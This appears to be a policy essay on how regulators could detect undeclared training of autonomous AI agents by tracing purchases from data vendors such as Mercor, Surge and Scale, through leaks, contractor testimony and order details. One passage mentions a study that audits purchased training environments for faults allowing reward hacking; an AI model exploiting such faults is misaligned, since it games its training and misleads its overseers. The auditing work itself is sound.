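Foody's reply to the charge of copying does not settle whether Mercor sold to Chinese developers, because Mercor could do so without helping them copy anyone. Forbes and ChinaTalk had already published evidence of sales. The remaining dispute was over how much of the work done for American clients had gone into the products that Chinese clients received. A vendor might resell an American client's own tasks, which could break an exclusive contract, or it might write new tasks using skills learned on the earlier project. Someone would have to compare the American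 client's tasks with the Chinese client's to tell which had happened.

Rival vendors are well placed to know about each other's customers because they often compete for the same contracts and hear who won, but they also gain when a competitor loses business. Scale can claim more consistency than most, since it turned down a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, but it has also lost much of its work with leading developers to other vendors. A monitor could reasonably request records based on a rival's accusation, but should not treat the accusation as proof of a sale.

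### What the case can test

The reporting gives some idea of the hit rate but not of the false-alarm rate, which is how often companies that build only permitted systems buy the same products. All the reported buyers were known AI developers, and none of them claimed to be building only tools.

The reporters also had an easier job than a monitor would, because they began with developers known to be training agents and asked where those developers bought their data. A monitor looking for undeclared training may not know which company to suspect, and might have to start with an unfamiliar buyer's name on an invoice.

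The Chinese buyers took few precautions. Tencent approached vendors at a conference, and an Alibaba employee apparently discussed purchases with Mercor directly. Developers breaking a ban could send someone with no visible connection to them. The vendors were somewhat more discreet and would not name their customers, but no one involved had a crime to deny. The journalists would therefore probably have less success with a buyer who was trying to hide.

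Chinese developers were also unusually dependent on foreign suppliers. Dagher cites Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Buying abroad made these developers stand out. An American developer could place the same orders with a local vendor without attracting attention, because many other American companies do the same.

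Unlike the journalists, a regulator could demand contracts and payment records from every vendor and punish false answers. Dagher expects such supervision to be manageable because data firms serve only a handful of well-known customers. For the same reason, a vendor would struggle to hide a large new customer from its own staff. The case doesn't show whether these advantages would overcome a determined buyer's precautions.

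The more contracts a developer signs, the more likely it is that at least one will become public. Suppose each contract independently has a 5 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that at least one of 20 does is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If the buyer's precautions cut the risk to 1 percent per contract, the chance falls to about 18 percent. In practice the risks are not independent, because one vendor employee may know about several contracts. But even fairly small precautions could make a large difference to a developer that has to buy repeatedly.

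People who talked about the sales to China may have had reasons that don't apply to other cases. Some in the industry call those sales shameful, according to Roko's Basilisk, and national rivalry gave both sources and reporters a reason to care about them. A domestic developer's order for practice tasks might not provoke the same reaction. A ban could make people in the industry more willing to report such orders if they thought breaking it was dangerous, or if the law rewarded them for reporting.

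### How long the sales took to come out

A monitor who wants to stop a training run needs to learn of the purchases before the run ends. The available dates allow only rough estimates of how long outsiders took to learn of a purchase, partly because nobody has published the date of any single sale. For the claim about Surge, the release dates of the two models give a minimum delay, since the developers must have received the environments before they finished training.

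| What became public | When it happened | When it was published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge's supposed sales to Z.ai | before GLM-4.6 came out, at the end of September 2025 | 6 January 2026 | more than three months |
| Surge's supposed sales to Moonshot | before Kimi K2 Thinking came out, in early November 2025 | 6 January 2026 | more than two months |
| The Chinese share of Mercor's revenue | April to June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | five weeks to four months |
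| The type of environment Mercor sold to Alibaba | before 5 August 2026, if Forbes and ChinaTalk describe the same dealings | 11 November 2026 | at least 14 weeks |

News of sales talks spread faster. Forbes described the meetings in Seoul within weeks of the conference. News that Mercor had won a US government contract also reached the press within weeks of the company telling its staff in late July. Far more people hear a conference pitch or a message to all staff than see the specification attached to an order.

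Delays of two to four months would often be too long for a monitor to prevent the training. Moonshot's and Z.ai's models were already public when SemiAnalysis published its belief about where the environments had come from. Kourabi and Patel report that contracts for expert work typically last at least a quarter, so a short project could be over before outsiders heard of it. A monitor could still use late evidence to justify an inspection or a penalty.

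The true delays are probably longer than those in the table, which includes only reported sales. ByteDance was already trying to buy from Scale in 2024, and Roko's Basilisk says Scale's rivals kept selling after Scale refused. If ByteDance found another American vendor that year, the sale could have gone unreported for more than a year before SemiAnalysis wrote about Surge.

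## What have leaks from vendors exposed about their clients' training projects?

The reporters who traced sales to Chinese developers relied largely on what people told them, but a leak can give outsiders the vendor's own working documents. Three of the five large vendors (Scale AI, Surge and Mercor) had such material exposed between June 2025 and March 2026, two through carelessness and one through theft. The leaks often identified clients but contained little evidence that anyone was training agents.

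### Scale AI's open files

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI kept project files for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some could also be edited by anyone with the link, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document* (Ticong, 2025). TechBriefly puts the total at 85 documents and thousands of pages. At least seven were Google manuals marked confidential, with advice on improving the company's chatbot, Bard. Others were training documents for a project codenamed Xylophone, which reporters were able to link to xAI.

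The Google manuals were evidence of chatbot work, which a developer of permitted tools would also commission. Those that use the name Bard were probably at least 16 months old when the press described them, because Google dropped that name in February 2024. A monitor could have learned from the manuals who Scale's clients had been, but not what those clients were training in mid-2025.

The files are probably genuine, because reporters read them in the system that Scale's contractors used, and Scale began restricting access after the article appeared. The editable files are less reliable, since anyone with the link could have changed the wording before reporters read them. People with editing rights can check a Google Doc's history of changes, but only while they still have access to the file.

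### Two leaks from Surge

In July 2025, Blum (2025) reported in the business magazine Inc. that Surge had left safety guidelines for its workers in a public Google Doc. According to Futurism, they covered medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content. Under one rule, workers had to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety", not as dangerous content. Rules like these are used to classify a chatbot's conversations. They would suit almost any chatbot, so they don't identify a client, and they have no particular connection with agents.

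Surge had last updated the guidelines in July 2024, but that doesn't show how long the file had been public. It could have been a year or a few days.

A second leak, which Business Insider reported later that month, did identify the client. It included a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's workers could and could not use while improving Anthropic's models. *Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic’s AI* (Price, 2025) lists Bloomberg and Harvard among the permitted sources and The New York Times and Reddit among the banned ones. According to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, the work's aims included making the model sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately. Accurate citation helps both tools that answer questions and agents that do research on their own, so the spreadsheet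 could not show which of them Anthropic had in mind.

Anthropic said it had not known about the spreadsheet and that its vendor had created it. This statement helps authenticate the file as Surge's but weakens it as evidence about Anthropic, because Surge may have chosen the websites itself. A developer accused of undeclared agent training could give the same answer about a vendor's task list. To refute that answer, a monitor would need the client's specification or messages in which the client approved the work.

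Surge locked the files shortly after Business Insider asked for comment. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* also reports that the spreadsheet stayed open until the reporters flagged it. Anyone hoping to use such files as evidence would therefore have to save them before contacting the vendor.

Both leaks gave an unrepresentative picture of Surge's business. Contrary Research, which studies private technology companies, reports that Surge moved towards agents in 2024 and had an internal organization for building RL environments by September 2025. A monitor who saw only the leaked papers would have taken it for a chatbot-rating company. This may be because the two kinds of work are organized differently. Rating rules have to reach thousands of contractors, and an open link is the easiest way to send them, whereas a small group of programmers can build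 an environment without sharing it so widely. If so, careless leaks will tend to show more rating work than agent training.

### The theft from Mercor

Attackers broke into Mercor in March 2026 after someone tampered with open-source software that it and thousands of other companies used. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which it sent to affected contractors, the intruder had access from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The extortion group Lapsus$ said on 30 March that it had stolen four terabytes, and Mercor had confirmed the breach by 2 April.

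Outsiders therefore knew about the theft within days, but they did not know what it had exposed about clients. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, described the claim that the theft had compromised clients' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed. The samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include workplace messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

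The four-terabyte figure came from the thieves, who wanted to sell the data. Nolan presented it as their claim. Two days later, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) attributed it to Mercor's findings, and by November a summary of 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the data industry, gave it as fact. Even if the figure is right, a monitor would learn little about training from most of the data. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, reports that about three of the four terabytes were interview recordings and identity documents.

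The most detailed description is *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis of two sample files totaling a fraction of a percent of the database the thieves claimed to have. It repeats The Wall Street Journal's list of six major clients and links some projects in the samples to named clients. It also mentions a project to build RL environments for consulting work, which is the clearest sign of agent training in any of these leaks, but that project's title doesn't include a client's name. The analysis does link a project to Amazon, but in that project people compared two models' answers, which is rating work. A monitor could conclude that somebody had ordered environments from Mercor, but would need another record to identify the client.

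The analysis is also weak evidence because it is anonymous and relies on the thieves' claims about important matters, including an allegation that Mercor had paid a ransom.

In its public account of the investigation, Mercor (2026) said that the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. Mercor had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, since OpenAI already does this with its Feather platform. A developer with something to hide could do the same and leave few tasks on a vendor's servers. However, a Wall Street Journal extract, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, reported that the exposed material allegedly included screenshots of workers' computers. The developer would therefore still run some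 risk, because a screenshot taken during a task could show its platform.

### Meta's departure and the contractors' lawsuits

Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days. According to The Next Web, Meta feared losing its training methods, meaning how it selects data and instructs the people who label it. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) also reported the suspension, but both articles relied on the magazine WIRED, so they count as one source. OpenAI investigated the breach without pausing its projects.

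Accounts conflict about what happened next. Mercor announced on 25 June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta said it had ended the relationship after a security review, and 茄子 wrote in late July that Meta had not returned. Perhaps Mercor did not count Meta as a frontier lab. In any case, a monitor should not treat a vendor's general statement about its customers as evidence about any one of them.

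Contractors sued Mercor almost at once. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions in the federal court for Northern California in April. By 23 April there were at least seven, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. According to one of the first complaints, the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. Mercor said the breach affected the sensitive information of only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Both statements could be true, because 40,000 is less than 1 percent of five million.

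Some plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' activity and sharing their data with clients. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative. The complaints do not independently confirm what the thieves took. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, the law firm behind one of the complaints, cites public reporting for the volume of data. The lawsuits could produce better evidence, since a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. But the plaintiffs want to know what happened to their own data and have little reason to ask what Mercor's clients were training.

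### Did the breach cost the United States its data advantage?

In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, an essay ChinaTalk published soon after the breach, Kannegieter argued that the theft threatened an important American advantage, because American laboratories owe much of their lead to expert data that is expensive to produce. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, while the thieves reportedly wanted $1 million for a non-exclusive copy of the data, or about 16 hours' worth of contractor pay. Kannegieter expected Chinese developers to try to get it, because Anthropic had recently accused three of them of training on Claude's outputs without permission. If rivals can copy both models and data, access to computing power matters more, so Kannegieter wants strong export controls on it and government help in securing data vendors.

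The argument depends on what was in the stolen files, and Kannegieter concedes that nobody outside knew how much of it was training data. Contractor pay is also an imperfect measure of the data's value to a rival, because a model stops learning from tasks once it can solve them. Chinese developers could lawfully buy from American vendors, and purchased environments come with support and no risk of incomplete or altered files. The breach may still have weakened the American advantage, but the legal sales probably did so more reliably.

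Kannegieter's argument also matters for detecting undeclared training, because a breach that exposes a vendor's existing clients can also supply a secret developer with stolen tasks. That developer would not appear in any vendor's accounts, so a monitor who saw no purchases might wrongly conclude that the developer had no agent task data. The payment to the thieves might be traceable, but a criminal group has no duty to keep records of its sales.

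### How far to trust a leaked file

The possibility of forgery makes any leaked file weaker evidence. Suppose a file that appears to show undeclared agent training has a 10 percent chance of surfacing if the developer is guilty, and a 1 percent chance if it is innocent, because someone might misread a lawful project. The likelihood ratio is 10. Suppose a rival, an extortionist or a hostile government might also plant a false file, adding one percentage point to both chances. The ratio falls to 11 divided by 2, or 5.5. A small risk of forgery lowers the ratio this much because genuine leaks are also rare.

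A monitor can reduce the risk of forgery by checking details that a forger would be unlikely to know, such as an internal project number that also appears on an invoice. The best check is to get the same record from the vendor by legal demand, which would also avoid most of the legal trouble that comes with stolen files.

American law does not ban all use of stolen files. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let the government keep and use papers that private individuals had stolen, because no official had taken part in the theft. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), it protected a broadcaster who aired an illegally recorded conversation of public importance but had played no part in recording it. Neither ruling would protect a monitor who commissioned a theft, and other countries have their own rules. Paying the thieves for a copy would encourage more attacks.

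Using the Mercor files raises a further ethical problem, because they contain the faces, identity documents and bank details of contractors who are not suspected of wrongdoing. An investigator searching them for one client's project would have to handle the private data of thousands of people. Using the open files at Scale and Surge is easier to justify because readers did not have to break in, though some files contained confidential information and Scale's included private emails.

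A regulator cannot plan inspections around leaks. Three large vendors leaked within ten months, which is more often than one might expect, but none of those leaks would have exposed a developer that bought from Turing or a small environment builder. The absence of a leak is therefore almost no evidence that a developer has done no undeclared agent training.

When a vendor serves several developers, its leaked records would let a monitor compare its clients. An order for tasks across law, medicine and accounting would be easier to interpret next to orders from developers known to be training agents. The comparison would be most useful if the suspect had ordered under its own name. The Scale files exposed work for three developers at once, and the Mercor breach put at least three at risk. If each developer had its own vendor, and every vendor were equally likely to leak, each developer would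 face the same risk of exposure, but the exposures would come one at a time.

Clients and vendors also react to leaks, which makes the next one less likely or less useful. Scale restricted its documents, Surge locked its folder, and Mercor says it has audited its outside software and added round-the-clock monitoring. It is less clear whether leaks drive clients away. Meta left Mercor, but other large customers stayed and Mercor's revenue kept growing. OpenAI also left Scale, but it was already winding down that work before the open files became news, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025).

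Moving the work in-house does not end leaks either, but it changes who sees them. In April 2026 Meta began collecting detailed records of workplace activity to improve its AI systems. By June it had paused the programme because employees' data had become visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Only Meta employees could see the records, so an outside monitor would have needed one of those employees to talk.

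## What can the people who write and grade the tasks tell a monitor?

A monitor can question contractors, which it can't do with a leaked file. Contractors know in detail what they asked a model to do and how they scored its answers. But many don't know which developer the work was for, and almost none know how the developer used it.

### What contractors see

*The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data. One of them, whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined a Mercor project that already had hundreds of workers. The workers wrote sample chatbot requests, ideal answers, and checklists for scoring other answers. Managers called the customer "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. They paused it two days after Katya started and then cancelled it.

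After only two days, Katya could have described the instructions, the scoring rules, the pay and the rough number of colleagues. Some contractors also see the model's attempts, because vendors pay them to find requests that it cannot yet handle. A linguist on one such project had been submitting three or four scoring checklists a week. By late 2025 he struggled to submit even one, because the model found the right papers for almost any obscure theory he asked about. His colleagues had the same trouble. A monitor could have learned from their accounts that a model was improving quickly in linguistics, though not whose model it was.

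Other contractors do work that looks much more like agent training. In what Mercor calls world-building, lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an invented company, with their own email accounts, calendars and chat. They produce a hundred or more documents for a business project, such as a mining company's decision on whether to start building data centers. A second team then looks for tasks that a model fails when it operates inside the simulated company, and writes the scoring rules. A monitor would learn more from a member of the second team, who has seen both the environment and the model working in it. Team names such as "Management Consulting World No. 133" suggest a very large project, but Dzieza's sources could only guess at its size and customer.

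Even the second team cannot see how the developer trains the model. A developer can use the same scoring rules to reward a model during RL, to choose good examples for supervised training or to test a finished product, and the contractor's work is identical in all three cases. Contractors also cannot tell from their work how much computing power the developer has.

A small-business owner in Michigan has a similarly partial view. According to Palazzolo's *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data* (2026), the vendor micro1 pays Robby Hogle $1,000 a task to try out AI models on the paperwork of his heating and air-conditioning firm. Hogle chooses tedious jobs, such as processing invoices or running payroll for 14 employees, and ranks the models on speed, efficiency and accuracy. He hopes to complete 150 to 200 tasks in a quarter. He knows what the models had to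 do because he set the tasks, but micro1 doesn't tell him whose models they are. A developer might use his rankings to train an agent or just to compare its product with its rivals'.

Unlike the journalists who traced the sales to China, contractors know about a project before the model has trained on its results. They also notice when it stops and starts. People in the industry told Dzieza that developers pause a job to see how the first batch of tasks affects the model, and then often ask for something slightly different. A pause followed by new instructions therefore suggests that training is under way, but only weakly, because developers also pause projects while they look for a cheaper vendor.

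### Who knows the client, and who is guessing

Some contractors know whom they are working for. Four people hired through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier told Business Insider about their work on Meta's chatbots (Smith, 2025). They said that users' personal details appeared unredacted more often in Meta's projects than in similar projects for other clients. Contractors who move between developers can make such comparisons, and a monitor could ask them which client's tasks gave a model the most freedom to act.

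*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, contains the largest body of testimony from American data workers. It surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Several interviewees knew they were working on Google products, although their employer was a vendor or a staffing firm that supplied the vendor. Others had no idea where their work went. One had labelled satellite images and wondered what they were used for.

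The survey can't show how common either situation is. The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The sample also includes few of the people a monitor would most want to hear from. Most respondents worked for firms such as Telus and GlobalLogic, and many rated search results or chatbot answers. Their median pay was $15 an hour, compared with a starting rate of $45 for the copywriting jobs that first attracted Katya.

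Contractors who are not told the client's name look for clues. The interface can be a good one, since anyone who logs in to OpenAI's Feather platform can probably tell that OpenAI is the client. Language and content are less reliable. On her second project, Katya rated chatbot conversations with people who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Many chatbots have users in both countries, so this was weak evidence of who the client was. A model's style can also mislead, because developers test their models alongside competitors', and the model a contractor recognizes may be a competitor's.

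Workers' guesses about a task's purpose go wrong in the same way. An audio worker called Ernest told Dzieza that people in his clips kept interjecting "huh" or "I see", so he assumed he was helping AI to hold natural conversations. He didn't know whether this was true. A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, recalls labelling aerial photographs of tire tracks and footpaths at informal border crossings. The labels could have helped border police catch migrants or helped an aid group find them. A monitor who interviews contractors should therefore record what the contractors saw separately from what they concluded.

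Contractors also can't easily tell how general a model is meant to be, and a ban on general agents would depend on that. PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product* reports that the vendor Handshake has 3,000 to 4,000 contractors working on Project Stagecraft, which simulates professional tasks from more than 400 occupations. That averages ten people or fewer per occupation. A nurse might see only nursing tasks and reasonably describe the project as a medical tool. To learn how broad the project is, a monitor would have to find contractors from many professions and confirm that they were all working on it.

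The vendor's managers would often make better witnesses. They know who pays and can see the whole order, though they don't always know the reason for it. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that developers "want to keep us in the dark", and that the company therefore keeps its contractors in the dark too.

### How likely is it that someone speaks?

With so many people on a project, it might seem certain that somebody would talk. Suppose that 300 contractors work on a secret agent project and that each has a 1 percent chance of speaking out. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

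1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

If each of 300 contractors has only a 0.1 percent chance of speaking, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26 percent. This result depends heavily on each contractor's chance of speaking, which nobody has measured. It also matters how many contractors know the client's name. If each has a 1 percent chance of speaking but only one in ten knows the name, the chance of hearing from someone who can name the client is again about 26 percent.

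In reality the contractors would not decide independently. They sign the same agreement, depend on the same managers and read the same messages, so whatever frightens one is likely to frighten the rest. Suppose that on nine projects out of ten everyone is too afraid to speak, while on the tenth each contractor has a 10 percent chance of speaking. The average is still 1 percent per person, but the chance of hearing from any given project is only about 10 percent, because nine projects in ten stay silent however many people work on them. Fear can also lift for everyone at once, because others may follow when one person speaks publicly and keeps working.

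A single report proves little, because contractors on lawful projects can misunderstand what they are doing. Suppose each of 300 contractors has a 1 percent chance of reporting undeclared agent training when it is happening, and a 0.1 percent chance of making the same report about a lawful project. The chance of at least one report is then 95 percent if the training is undeclared and 26 percent if the project is lawful, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.7.

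On a larger project, receiving at least one report is even weaker evidence. With 3,000 contractors and the same individual chances, at least one report is almost certain if the training is undeclared, and 95 percent likely if it is lawful. The ratio falls to about 1.05. The number of reports would be more informative, since the monitor should expect about 30 if the training is undeclared and three if it is lawful. But 30 contractors who share a chat channel may all be repeating one colleague's guess, so a monitor would want to know what each person had seen directly before counting their reports separately.

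### Why contractors keep quiet

Confidentiality agreements are standard in the industry. Contractors who discover the client's name are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues on the same project, according to Dzieza. One Mercor agreement lets them say little more than that they provide expertise in some field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Some contractors are so afraid of breaking the rules that they invent new codenames for codenamed projects when they post in public forums. For example, they might call a project named Raven "Poe". A monitor who searched the forums for "Raven" would miss those posts, and one who found both names might count two projects.

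Such non-disclosure agreements can prevent workers from discussing their jobs even in private. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes a worker who reviewed graphic material and could not explain her job even to her psychotherapist, so she said she worked for a call centre. Opposition is growing, and a Kenyan association of data labelers is campaigning against what *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) calls "draconian non-disclosure agreements".

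Vendors have ordinary business reasons for secrecy. A list of tasks shows what a developer's model cannot yet do, and the customers who left Scale AI after Meta's investment may have been protecting that information. Published tasks also lose value as tests, because other models may train on the answers. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that secrecy also keeps prices down, because contractors who cannot prove what they have done cannot use their experience to demand higher pay. All of these motives apply to lawful projects, so a monitor should not treat a strict confidentiality agreement as a sign of forbidden work.

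Surveillance makes it harder for contractors to pass information to a regulator. Mercor contractors install a program called Insightful, which tracks their working time to the second and, according to Dzieza, monitored everything one of them did on his computer. Data companies say they need such software to count hours and to stop contractors from having a chatbot do the work. A contractor who copied a project's instructions for a regulator might leave a trace in the software's records. But Dzieza describes one contractor who switched the software off and worked unpaid when he ran over his target time, and another who switched it off to get help from chatbots. A contractor could also photograph the screen with a phone, which the software would not detect. The software's records could also help a regulator with the power to demand them, because they show which programs people used on a project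 and for how long.

The strongest pressure is probably the fear of losing work, because vendors can end it without giving a reason. Workers on Surge's platform log in one day and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 31 percent of respondents said they had been suspended, most of them without pay. One of Mercor's projects for Meta, with about 5,000 workers, ended early. When Mercor offered thousands of them the same job for less money, it also stopped them from messaging each other directly. Whatever Mercor's reason, workers who can't talk to each other will find it harder to work out what a project is for.

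### Does the law protect a vendor's contractors?

The best-known recent American law would not help most of the people who write and grade tasks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects employees of large AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lawyer who writes tasks for Mercor is not the developer's employee and does not assess its risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, covered independent contractors as well as employees, but contractors could rely on its protection only if Congress passed the bill.

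European law offers broader protection. The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers self-employed people and those who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the act. A contractor in France who reported such a breach through the proper channels would therefore have a much better claim to protection than one in Texas.

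The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects American contractors from liability under trade-secret law when they confidentially give a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not stop a vendor from dropping them, and it does not cover talking to a journalist. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse anyone from answering a valid subpoena, so a regulator with subpoena power could question contractors who would have been afraid to volunteer information.

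Contractors might gain more protection through lawsuits about their employment status. Dzieza reports that by March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months, arguing that the company controls them so closely that they are employees. If California's courts agreed, the state's general whistleblower law could protect them when they reported suspected lawbreaking to the government.

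Two difficulties would remain. These laws mostly protect people who report a breach of some legal rule, and training a general agent is not in itself illegal today. A ban would need to explicitly cover reports from suppliers' contractors. Retaliation would also be harder for contractors to prove. An employee dismissed after complaining can show a court the date and usually a stated reason, but a contractor whose tasks have run out would have to prove that the vendor withheld them as punishment.

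### Should a monitor recruit them?

The people who would take the risk are often the ones it could hurt most. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 22 percent said they had been homeless because they could not afford housing. Many better-paid experts are also vulnerable. Several of Dzieza's interviewees had turned to this work after losing their usual income, and one screenwriter was supporting a child alone. Adio Dinika, a researcher quoted by Tech Policy Press, said of a project in which data workers described their own conditions that some still worked for the companies concerned and would face consequences for taking part.

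Paying informants would reduce their losses but also give them a reason to exaggerate. Even a modest reward would tempt someone who earns $15 an hour and has no tasks this week, and contractors know so little about a project's purpose that they could exaggerate without saying anything they know to be false. Making the reward depend on the outcome of an inspection would discourage made-up claims, but informants might wait years to be paid.

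There is also a reasonable case for listening to data workers, many of whom already want to speak. AWU-CWA and TechEquity call for them to be able to raise concerns publicly without fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement, and some respondents worried that their work would serve war or policing. Refusing to hear them would not make them safer. A monitor can offer a confidential channel through a lawyer or union without approaching workers to ask them to inform on their employer.

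A contractor's knowledge is also easier to use as a lead than as proof. A former contractor might remember a project's codename, what month it ran and that a model was working inside a simulated bank. A regulator could use those details to demand the order and the client's specification from the vendor, and would not have to name the contractor in the case.

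## Can purchases for autonomous agents be told apart from purchases for ordinary tool use?

Developers of permitted tool systems need many of the same environments and tasks as developers of autonomous agents, so a monitor who learns that a developer has ordered practice tasks in a simulated office still has to find out how the developer will use them. Some orders would suit an agent much better than a tool, but a monitor would usually have to read the specification to notice, because the invoices could be identical.

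### One environment, three uses

According to Barber and Denain, developers can use the same environment for RL, for benchmarking (measuring how good a model is) or for producing trajectories for supervised training. Foody called environments "the places where models practice the work and get measured" in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). Dagher describes a test suite for which Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days building simulated firms, with internal files and working software. Agents could also train in those firms.

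Vendors sometimes know which use a customer has in mind. Barber and Denain say that environment companies "don't always have full visibility", but an employee of one start-up told them that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. If that ratio were typical, RL would account for 91 to 95 percent of the two combined, and a developer's claim to have bought only for testing would be unusual. But this is one employee's impression of one firm's customers before any ban. Under a ban, lawful developers might buy more tests, partly to show that their systems could not do what the law forbade.

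A developer can also change how it uses a purchase after the sale. Kourabi and Patel report that developers keep the trajectories and logs from earlier runs and use them in later training. A developer that bought an environment intending to use it for testing could train on the recordings a year later without placing another order.

Some buyers might not train models at all. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, plan to check environments from Chinese vendors for faults that allow reward hacking. They say that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi published for its MiMo model had leaks in their logs of code changes. A safety group like this could hold thousands of environments for a lawful purpose.

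Even proof of RL would leave the main question open, because developers can use RL to train a tool as well as an agent.

### Why a permitted assistant needs similar data

An assistant that only answers questions still has to take some actions. Suppose a user asks which of five companies has grown fastest over the past five years. The assistant must search for the accounts, open the right files, send the figures to a calculator and write an answer. It might pick the wrong year or misread a table, so its developer trains it on similar questions. In that training, the files and the calculator are the environment, each question is a task, and a program that checks the figures is the grader.

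Barber and Denain describe almost exactly this product, a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, which finance professionals use to look up market data. One of its tasks is to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies. Because the user sets a bounded job and gets a number back, a rule that permitted tools would probably permit this.

The recorded data would look similar too. When HUD, an environment firm, turns a program into an environment, it adds a layer of software that lists the commands a model may give. Kourabi and Patel explain that these commands, such as clicking on a point on the screen or typing text, are known as tool calls. A request to a calculator is also a tool call. A trajectory from an assistant and one from an agent would therefore both consist of tool calls and their results, though the agent's might be much longer.

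硅星人Pro gives two examples of office tasks that show the difference. In the easy one, a model enters a few invoices into an expenses system, and the grader checks the amounts and dates. In the hard one, a manager writes only that he wants to go to Shanghai next week to see someone. The model must search his messages, email and calendar to work out whom he means and when they could meet, then arrange the trip. For this task, the vendor must supply working copies of the email, calendar and booking systems. A developer of a lawful assistant might order the email and calendar copies so that the assistant could answer questions such as "When am I free next week?"

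### Which features of an order are informative?

Task length may help distinguish the two kinds of purchase. Founders told Barber and Denain that demand was moving towards long tasks, in which an agent works through several browser tabs and then submits something. An order for tasks of several hundred steps would suit an autonomous agent better than an assistant that uses a calculator. But a lawful research assistant might run a hundred searches to answer one hard question. The number of steps also depends on the interface, since a model can make a pivot table with one line of code or a dozen mouse clicks. Hours of human work would therefore be a fairer measure of task length than the number of commands.

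The number of messages from a person is a weak sign of whether a task is meant for an autonomous agent or an ordinary tool. Developers also want agents that can cope with interruptions, and Kourabi and Patel describe environments in which a Slack message arrives halfway through a programming job and asks for a change. Benchmarks usually contain a single instruction, so an order without human turns might be for lawful testing. The purpose of the messages would be a more useful sign. The developer is probably training a supervised tool if the model must wait for approval before each important action, but is teaching it to work alone if it loses points for asking a question.

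How freely a model can act is probably a better clue than either. A model that can send messages, spend money and delete records can carry out a plan, while one that can only search a mailbox is limited to looking things up. 硅星人Pro reports that many Chinese vendors still deliver static material, in which someone has already worked through the task and marked each step. Such an environment may not be able to respond if the model tries another route. A live environment responds to whatever the model does, which an agent needs to find its own way. A tool developer could also want a live environment, because a test is more realistic when the model can make mistakes and see the consequences.

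The range of fields in an order matters most if the ban covers only general agents. An order covering accounting, medicine, law and engineering would suggest a general agent, but developers need the same range for general assistants and broad benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's benchmark GDPval contains more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, according to Kourabi and Patel. SaaS-Bench, from the Chinese vendor UniPat, tests models on 23 business applications with only 106 tasks.

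A developer can also hide this range by splitting the training across several models. 硅星人Pro describes developers training separate models for separate fields and then combining their abilities in one model. DeepSeek, for example, has published a method in which several specialist models teach a single student model. Each order would appear to be for a narrow system, which the law might allow. A monitor would have to combine all of the developer's orders to see how many fields they covered.

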